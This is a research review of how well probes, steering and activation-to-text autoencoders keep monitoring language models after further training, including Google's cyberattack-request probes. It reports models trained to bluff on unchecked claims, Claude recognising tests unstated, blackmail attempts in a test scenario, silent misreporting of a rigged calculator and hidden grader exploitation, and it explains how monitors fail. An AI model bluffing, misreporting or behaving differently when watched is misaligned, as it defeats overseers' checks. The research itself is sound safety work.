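A rotation of 35 degrees should leave 82% of the separation, which would lower a high AUROC only modestly. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of it in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Some of the rotation was probably towards directions along which the prompts barely vary, which has almost no effect on the scores. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These turned about as far as the harm direction, so distillation doesn't seem to have affected the representation of harm in particular.

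The cutoff was less reliable after distillation. The probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled versions. The AUROC hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only that would miss the extra false alarms.

A probe can transfer badly for a fairly simple reason. Leask and Al Moubayed found that some poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models was partly due to simple transformations of the activation space, and that the structure of the space had changed less than other methods indicated. In such cases, researchers might be able to correct the old probe instead of replacing it.

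In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tried a correction of this kind on a harder problem, moving probes between six models from four families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models of a pair, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. This required no labels from the new model. On tasks that concern only the input, such as recognising harmful requests, the rotated difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the advantage over guessing achieved by probes fitted directly to the new model.

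Probes that predict a model's own behaviour did worse. In one task, the probe had to predict whether the model would switch its answer to agree with a biased user. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes. Part of the drop came from different models switching on different questions, which meant the old model's labels were often wrong for the new one. Further training could cause the same problem within one model. If feedback makes a model less likely to give in to users, labels from the earlier version no longer describe its behaviour, and rotating the probe can't correct them.

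### Sycophancy and the link between activations and answers

A direction can persist through post-training while its relation to other states changes. Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on sycophantic lies in both base and chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but in the chat versions it was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The directions for ordinary truth and for sycophantic lying were also more alike in the base models. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

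Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But they fitted a separate probe to each version, so their figures show how far a truth direction generalises within a model. They don't show whether a probe fitted to the base model and applied unchanged to the chat model would have done better or worse. The figures also don't isolate the effect of feedback, since Meta trained its chat models on examples too. Even 0.74 is a weak result, so the problem already existed before post-training made it worse.

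Post-training can also change how a model's answers relate to information already in its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. On average, post-training made the answers worse, shrinking the gap between the two classes by 0.34, measured in units of the spread within a class.

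On the truth of negated statements, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this distinction until post-training corrected them. Nobody had rewarded these base models for hiding anything, so a mismatch between probe and answer is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty.

Laubrock also swapped activations between versions of the same model to find where the change in authorship judgments arose. From the middle layers onwards, the change came from activations at the question and answer that follow the text, not from those at the text itself. This suggests that further training could affect a probe that reads the end of a prompt more than one that reads the text, though Laubrock tested the models' answers and not a probe's readings.

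### Rewarding a claim that nobody checks

The comparisons so far involve either training on examples or a mixture of training methods. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training with reward alone. They applied a probe from before the reward training to the resulting models.

Their main task uses small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules (such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2") and a goal, and asks whether the goal follows. The model can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers deliberately reward one claim without a valid proof:

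| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | b |
| "Underivable" with a correct list | r |
| "Underivable" with an incorrect list | 0 |

The setup imitates code review. Tests can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct, so a reward based on tests will reinforce the verdict "correct" whenever the tests miss a fault.

No valid proof exists for an underivable puzzle. Answering "derivable" there is a bluff that always earns b, while the honest answer earns r only if the model gets the list right, which happens with probability p. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each puzzle and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On these puzzles alone, it favours honesty when

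p × r / b > 1

Suppose the reward is 0.6 for a bluff and 0.7 for a correct list, and the model gets 77% of its lists right. The average reward for honest answers is then 0.54, so training favours the bluff.

The derivable puzzles complicate matters, because "derivable" is the right answer there and learning to give it on those puzzles also makes it more likely on the others. Bottman and Oblomkov write the full condition as

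p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on puzzles for which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from the derivable ones. This pull fades once the model answers the derivable puzzles correctly almost every time. A run just above the simple threshold therefore becomes less honest at first and then recovers. At a ratio of 1.07, honest answers on underivable puzzles fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the first evaluations, then rose again.

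The simple threshold predicted the outcome of training well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, including two code models and a mathematics task where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run above the threshold of 1 collapsed, meaning that it ended with at most 20% honest answers. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. At 0.95, all four runs with a working checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. Four other runs received random rewards with the same initial average, and all collapsed because random rewards don't train the model to produce better lists.

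Raising the reward for honesty also helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

### What the old probe read after the collapse

Before any reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe to tell derivable from underivable puzzles, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They chose the layer by the probe's accuracy on the starting model, which was 99%. They later applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. All ten were trained from the same 3-billion-weight starting model under various rewards, so they are repeated runs and not independent models.

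The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99 in the collapsed models, so derivable puzzles still nearly always scored above underivable ones. But at its old cutoff the probe called 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles derivable. Probes refitted on the same models were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate. Four of the runs with a working checker, including two that recovered or never collapsed, show how the old cutoff failed as honesty declined:

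| Ratio p × r / b | Honest answers on underivable puzzles | AUROC of frozen probe | Accuracy at old cutoff | Accuracy of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 100% | 1.000 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 0.999 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 0.93 | 35% | 0.999 | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 | 50.8% | 97.5% |

The scores, where positive means "derivable", explain this pattern. In the runs that ended honest, underivable puzzles averaged between −18 and −9. In the collapsed runs they averaged between +2 and +13, which is above the cutoff but still below the derivable puzzles, at +22 to +27. The scores still ranked underivable puzzles below derivable ones, but the cutoff at zero no longer separated them, as in the toy case of a moved cutoff.

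This would be a particularly bad failure for a monitor, because its errors would match the model's. The model would label an underivable goal derivable, and the probe would usually do the same at its old cutoff. Anyone who took the match as confirmation would become more confident in the bluff. A new cutoff would largely fix the problem, but choosing one requires puzzles with known answers, or at least some reason to suspect the old cutoff has failed.

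Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it, so they call the behaviour bluffing. Surface cues probably don't explain the probe's success, because each underivable puzzle differs from a derivable twin in a single symbol. But the probe might be tracking small differences in the probabilities the model gives its answers. A model that always answers "derivable" could still give "underivable" a probability of one in a thousand where it is correct and one in a million elsewhere. A probe that tracked this difference would rank the puzzles correctly even if the model had no assessment separate from its answer. Before feedback training, the model was honest on 99% of the underivable puzzles, so the probe's training labels could hardly distinguish the truth from the model's upcoming answer. Comparing the probe's ranking with the ranking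 given by the answer probabilities would help to settle whether the probe detects a separate assessment.

The results were similar but weaker on harder puzzles, with proofs three steps deep. The starting probe was only 90% accurate on these, and its AUROC in the six collapsed runs was 0.895 to 0.953. All the evidence comes from one small model, one kind of logic puzzle and at most 160 steps of training. It shows that a frozen cutoff can fail this way, but not how often this happens in large assistants.

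### How far rewards move a direction

A refitted probe can't reveal a failure of this kind, because refitting gives it a new direction and cutoff. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used refitted probes to compare Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that others had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The probes distinguished 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00 in both versions. But their directions differed greatly between the two versions, with an average cosine of about 0.45 and a minimum of 0.17 in the middle layers.

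Nabi concludes that the information persisted while its geometry changed. The experiment offers limited support for this because the model has only 0.6 billion weights. A text-only baseline also reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the probes may have distinguished mathematical vocabulary from trivia. Nabi doesn't report how the old direction performed on the new model, and this can't be inferred from the cosine. In the earlier example of a user's expectations, two directions also had a cosine of 0.45, yet both ranked every statement correctly. Without control directions like those Tsatsos built, it is also unclear whether this direction moved more than any other.

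Training with rewards doesn't always change activations this much. Tsatsos tested at least three public models that were trained from their base models with reward alone. On the same prompts, their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out of his main results, reasoning that a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

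Probes for deception in general may be more fragile. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which, after training with rewards for checkable answers, such probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 outside the domain they were fitted on, although the training never used their scores. Bottman and Oblomkov report that probes refitted for the task's own domain still separated honest code from code that exploited the tests. The low average could mean that deception looks different in the activations after training, but Jayabahu's own experiments showed that a score below 0.5 can also arise when the labels don't make clear what the probe should detect.

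### Why a reward leaves the inside open

GRPO uses only the model's answers, their probabilities and their rewards, so several internal changes can lead to the same reward but affect a probe differently.

Suppose that a model answers "derivable" whenever

h₁ + h₂ + c > 0

where h₁ and h₂ are two numbers in its activations and c is a constant in its weights. An underivable puzzle gives h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 0, and c starts at 0, so the total is −1 and the model answers honestly. If the reward favours bluffing, training could raise h₁ to 1, raise h₂ to 2, or raise c to 2. Each change brings the total to 1 and produces the same answer. A frozen probe that reads only h₁ would report "derivable" after the change to h₁ and "underivable" after either of the others. The reward is identical in all three cases, so it can't determine which of them occurs.

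The starting weights and the details of training influence this. Llama-3.1-8B was one of Jayabahu's models that gave every rival the same answer, with a probe score of 0.815. In a second run on the same task, with a different update size and number of examples, the model learned to lie about the secret bit, and the probe scored 0.056.

A model's training history can matter as much as its latest reward. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same starting model at one payoff ratio, either from the start or after first training it with a reward given only for valid proofs and correct lists. The models trained at that ratio from the start ended 20% to 47% honest, and the old probe was 66% to 73% accurate at its old cutoff. With the earlier training, the models ended 78% to 82% honest and the probe was about 90% accurate. Someone who knew only the final reward could not have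 predicted which cutoff would work.

Training a model with a probe's reading as the reward can make that reading less reliable, so *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a property remains detectable after such training.

### Examples, rewards and written principles

Training on examples also doesn't specify what the activations should be. It raises the probability of each token in a given answer, while a reward usually depends on the answer as a whole. Some evidence suggests that reward training changes the model less internally, even though it is the looser constraint. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that training on examples created many features that were almost unique to the resulting model, whereas training by reward largely kept the original ones. The paper attributes this to the fact that a reward for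 the final answer doesn't force the model to adopt a particular style of reasoning. The model can then increase its reward through small changes to what it already does.

Laubrock's results also give reason not to attribute every change to feedback. In the two models with a released version from each training stage, the change in authorship judgments occurred while the models were learning from examples, before any training on preferences. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training examples. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but reversed on chat messages, as did those of a probe fitted to news texts in the base model. The model had apparently learned a cue that worked for news but gave the wrong answer for chat, as a probe can also do.

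The evidence also doesn't show that training on examples harms a probe more than training on rewards does. Tsatsos's probes kept their ranking in distilled models, which had learned from examples alone, and in Bottman and Oblomkov's models reward alone ruined a cutoff. Tsatsos also cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in which the internal mechanism of refusal depended on the post-training method. Jayabahu compared models that had learned to lie through rewards with models that lied because a prompt told them to, but an apparent difference between them did not reappear in other model families when the paired models behaved alike. None of these experiments trains one base model to the same behaviour, once with examples and once with rewards, and then applies the same frozen truth probe to both versions, so they don't measure how much the training method affects the probe.

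Developers can collect feedback by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model towards their choices. They can also write principles, such as "don't help with weapons", and have a language model judge answers against them, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. Written principles give the judge an explicit standard that anyone can read. But if the model is trained only on the judge's preferences, the principles constrain its outputs in the same way as human preferences do, and they constrain its activations no more than human preferences do.

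Written principles might still lead to more stable probe readings if they make the feedback more consistent, since a model that gets similar feedback for similar cases is less likely to learn separate habits for each. The model might also learn to recognise the wording of the principles, which could look like recognition of harm in a probe's readings. The experiments above don't distinguish between these possibilities, because Bottman and Oblomkov's rewards came from a program and the chat models that Du, Ying and Tsatsos studied went through mixed training. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with human preferences and the other with judgments from written principles, until they behaved alike. It would then compare frozen and refitted probes in both, including their cutoffs.

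## Changing activations and checking readings by other methods

To test whether a model uses a distinction that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. Steering adds a direction to an activation:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets how far to push and which way. Setting α = −(v · x) erases the direction. Researchers can make either change at one token or at all of them, and in one layer or several.

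Suppose two numbers in an activation, a and b, are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers use only a. A probe that reads b is as accurate as one that reads a, yet changing b has no effect on the model's answers. A probe along the difference of means, (2, 2), weights both numbers equally. Steering along that direction changes the answers, but only because it changes a. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that the model uses everything the probe reads.

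A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length. That control may be too weak. In Ying and colleagues' data, activations varied mainly along about 1% of the available dimensions, so a random direction lies mostly in the remaining dimensions, where changes may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is a direction that separates two classes unrelated to the state, such as long and short questions. Researchers also need to check that the steered model still writes sensible text, because incoherent answers may be mistaken for a reduction in lying.

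### Truth directions and factual questions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their general truth direction and along domain-specific ones, which they had found by first erasing the directions that several datasets share. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they measured how steering changed this difference:

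log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the ratio of the two probabilities typically rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. The effects were larger on the tenth of questions where the model had been most confident of the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11). They were minimal where the model had favoured the wrong answer, so steering adjusted its confidence more than it corrected mistakes.

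The paper describes no comparison with random directions, which matters for effects this small. The test also favoured directions fitted on factual statements, because all its questions were factual. The general direction partly reflects sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the answers. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. But pushing activations along a sum also pushes them along each of its parts, as in the example of a and b. The explanation therefore works only if some parts, perhaps the one for sycophancy, counteract the others.

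### The same push at two points in a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues, who found that truth readings can reverse during a conversation, also tested whether the effect of steering can reverse. They fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before Gemma's answer, whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about chakras, it made "No" more likely. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation on that topic.

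The effect of changing activations along a direction depends on how later layers process the change, and those layers also use the rest of the conversation. A direction could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use on an opening question and fail it twenty turns later. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemma uses the truth direction whose readings reversed, because Lampinen and colleagues had read that direction at the answer itself.

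### Detecting a behaviour and producing it

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, sycophancy and recognising high-stakes situations. To find directions for each behaviour, they used the difference of means, logistic regression, and an "attention" probe, a logistic regression that also learns which tokens to weight most. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it.

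They measured the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, they steered the activations for a transcript without the behaviour, and the model answered whether the behaviour was present. An effect of 0 means steering didn't change the model's judgement, and 1 means it moved the judgement as far as a real example would. In the second, the steered model wrote replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The table covers test examples from a different source or subject than the training examples.

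| Behaviour and test examples | Best detector (AUROC) | Largest effect on the model's judgement at strength 2 | Score of the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression (0.706) | Difference of means (0.35) | At most 1.3 points from 6.7 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression (0.774) | Difference of means (1.34) | From 1.67 to at most 2.38 |
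| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Attention probe (0.77) | Near 1, with one exception |

Bajwa and Poesio found that the method that detected a behaviour best was never the one that steered it best. This finding applies to methods rather than single directions, because they refitted the directions at the layers they steered. For high stakes, they detected at layer 20 and steered at layers 6 to 10. They never steered with the last-token probe that detected sycophancy best.

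The deception directions come from paired instructions, so they also test persona directions in unfamiliar contexts. On the AI Liar scenarios, the logistic regression probe that averages over tokens had an AUROC above 0.95, but steering along its direction moved the model's judgement slightly the wrong way, by −0.087 at strength 2 and +0.087 at strength −2. Evidently, a probe can detect deception nearly perfectly and still give little information about what steering along its direction will do.

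Changing the model's judgement also rarely changed its behaviour. The exception in the table is the difference of means for sycophancy at strength 1. The score for sycophantic replies jumped to 9.42, while the model became less likely to call a steered transcript sycophantic. The replies also became much less coherent, scoring 4.17 compared with 9.21 at half the strength. A study that reported only one of these measurements could have reached a different conclusion about whether the direction works, depending on which one it chose. All the steered examples started without the behaviour, so these results don't show whether the directions could suppress it.

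### Directions defined by their effects

Researchers can also find directions by their effect on the model's output instead of from labelled examples. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method that Anthropic uses on its Claude models. For each word-like token in the vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction per token at each layer. To test whether the model uses a concept, they swap the amounts of two such directions in an activation and leave the rest unchanged.

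When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active although the word never appears. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues then fitted difference-of-means probes for the unstated concepts and split each probe's direction into two parts. The first combined up to 25 of their token directions and typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping only this part gave the intended answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder gave it in 28%, or 6% when they stopped the swap from changing the token directions in later layers. Most of each probe's direction therefore carried information about the concept but had little effect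 of its own on the answer, like b in the example.

Whether the model uses a direction also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages that never name their own language. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The correct language was about equally readable from the activations in all four tasks, even though the swap affected only two of them. The results were similar across eight passages.

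### Reliable signs that the model does not use

When the model continues the Spanish passage, the "Spanish" reading correctly indicates which language it will write in, even though changing the reading doesn't change the language. Similarly, warming a thermometer's bulb doesn't warm the room, but the thermometer is still reliable because the room's temperature determines its reading. A probe that fails a steering test can therefore still be reliable, as long as the state it indicates continues to determine its reading.

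If changing a pattern doesn't affect the model's answers, it is harder to establish what the probe indicates. The pattern might be a leftover copy of the prompt, or a side effect of something that merely accompanies the state in the test data. It might also be more fragile under further training. If a reward depends only on the model's answers, and the pattern doesn't affect them, the reward doesn't push training to either preserve or change the pattern, so researchers have to measure whether the reading survives.

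A direction can also steer a model well but be a poor sign of its internal state. For example, models could often misbehave without the backdoor direction that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, so a monitor that tracked only this direction could miss those cases.

Researchers can check a reading of a model's activations by comparing it with the result of a method that works differently. One candidate is a method that describes the activations in words.

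### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models that both start from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn together, and the verbaliser's reward is higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The researchers measure success as

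share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They start out readable because the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. In principle the two models could develop a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

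Unlike a probe, the method needs no labels and no prior guess about what to look for. If an auditor asked whether a model suspects a test, the question might prompt a plausible guess, whereas the verbaliser gets no such cue. However, the verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and a linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

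### Evaluation awareness that Claude did not state

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better in tests than in real use. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

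Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model grade each token's description for awareness of being evaluated. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

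These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description had a chance p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a transcript would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A false alarm rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling more tokens would raise that share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

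### Which checks agreed

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. They also steered the model with a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that announces a test with a similar prompt that doesn't. Steering towards "test" raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

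The steering result shows that the verbaliser can report a signal that researchers have put into the activations, but not that its descriptions of an unsteered model are right. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but the activations may still represent that a prompt looks like an exam question without the model concluding that someone is testing it. The grader had instructions to separate the two, but the distinction was hard to draw.

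An effect on behaviour is better evidence that the model uses this recognition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for one in Sonnet 4.5, using versions of the same blackmail scenario. They erased the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" and ran 180 trials. The share of trials in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. This drop is largely expected, because the erased directions promote saying such words. The change in the model's actions is more informative. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 trials, compared with none in 180 without the erasure. In most trials it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The comparison is with an unaltered model, so erasing the same number of unrelated directions would help to rule out general damage as the cause of the change.

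Evidence from outside the activations supports some of the other findings from the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

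In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features found by a sparse autoencoder affect the output, also showed an early "ends in 91" feature outweighing the calculator's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

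The researchers also steered with edited descriptions. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered along the difference. Odd answers were more common than when they steered along a random direction, and every answer was still a number. The edit changed the consequence without mentioning which answer to give, so the effect can't come from simply promoting a word. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

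Agreement between two methods that read the same activations can rule out an error peculiar to one of them, but the same cue in the activations could still mislead both. The training data behind the language switching is stronger corroboration because it doesn't depend on reading activations.

Another independent check is to test readings on a model whose motive is already known. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Automated auditors could identify the motive without seeing the training data, by using a sparse autoencoder and talking to the model, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve their success. An autoencoder applied to a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed that the model was exploiting its grader, while one applied two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual biases.

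### False details and missed signs

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors don't become rarer with more training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the input text, so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

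The method can also miss a state that the model reports in its reply. On the blackmail evaluation, suspicion of a test appeared more often in Opus 4.6's replies than in the descriptions. One reason is that the descriptions covered only 50 random tokens per reply, and a reply can be several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it, so descriptions that show no awareness are weak evidence that the model had none.

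Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe could score the whole transcript, and the autoencoder could then translate only selected passages. The autoencoder would also need checking after the model is trained further. Anthropic usually builds one from an early version of a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it seems to transfer well between versions, but they did not study this carefully. Like a frozen probe, an autoencoder that isn't retrained could become inaccurate as the model changes, though its errors would be in fluent sentences.

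## Experience with probes in deployed systems

A company with millions of users has too many conversations for experts to read, but it can afford to run a probe on all of them. Google uses probes to detect misuse of public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues describe the experiments behind them. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's request, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask about the same techniques as criminals. For example, someone who asks how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may well be trying to prevent a similar attack.

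### What the researchers kept out of training

The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and only 41 were multi-turn conversations. The researchers also tested on multi-turn conversations but didn't use them to choose the cutoff. Very long inputs appeared only in the tests. For ordinary traffic, the researchers trained on requests from one Google product, chose the cutoff using requests unrelated to code, and tested on coding requests from another Google product.

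Each long input was a short request surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Because these inputs are artificial, they are better evidence of how length affects a probe than of what people usually ask when they submit long documents.

When choosing the cutoff, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request. They weighted it 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question, because they could accept occasionally flagging those questions.

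### Why an average misses a short passage

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose the 20 tokens that state a harmful request each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the cutoff is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.88, and in one of 900,000 tokens it is −0.9999. A lower cutoff wouldn't help, because an entirely harmless prompt would score −1 and ordinary variation in scores would be much larger than the difference.

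An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the problem returns when the prompt is long enough. If each harmful token gets about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight in the 1,000-token prompt but only 6% in the longest one.

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution. The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ, and then computes

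score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Each vₕ is a separate learned direction, and the score is the sum of the highest values that any token reaches along each direction. In the example, with a single direction, the maximum is 5 however long the prompt is. But with a maximum, every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded the cutoff, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger the probe about 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would trigger it almost always.

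A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ]

Both sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t, and αⱼ is the learned weight of token j. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.4, which is below the cutoff. A harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 5 still contains windows that average 5.

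### What design and training data each contributed

The errors follow the same pattern as the example. "Weighted error" combines the four kinds of error shown here with others and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Long harmful requests missed | Long ordinary requests flagged | Multi-turn harmful conversations missed | Short ordinary requests flagged | Weighted error |
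|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| Highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
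| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes had the same kind of training but differ in how they combine token scores. The second uses a running average and a maximum, which cut misses on long inputs from 99.1% to 1.7%. A direction fitted on short requests therefore still responded to harmful passages in very long inputs, but the first probe's averaging had hidden the response. However, the second probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

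The linear probes may look worse than they should. On public datasets, the same training setup produced linear probes with a median AUROC of 0.814, while earlier researchers had reached 0.944 with logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for larger probes. The attention probe is a fairer baseline for the window design. Its weighted error was 3.53%, which fell to 2.64% with window averages. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The window design beat the attention probe in more than 99% of resampled comparisons.

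The researchers also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to write and test about 2,500 designs. It independently produced maximum-based probes, and its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%. Maximum-based designs help specifically when input length changes. On the public datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, plain attention did slightly better than MultiMax.

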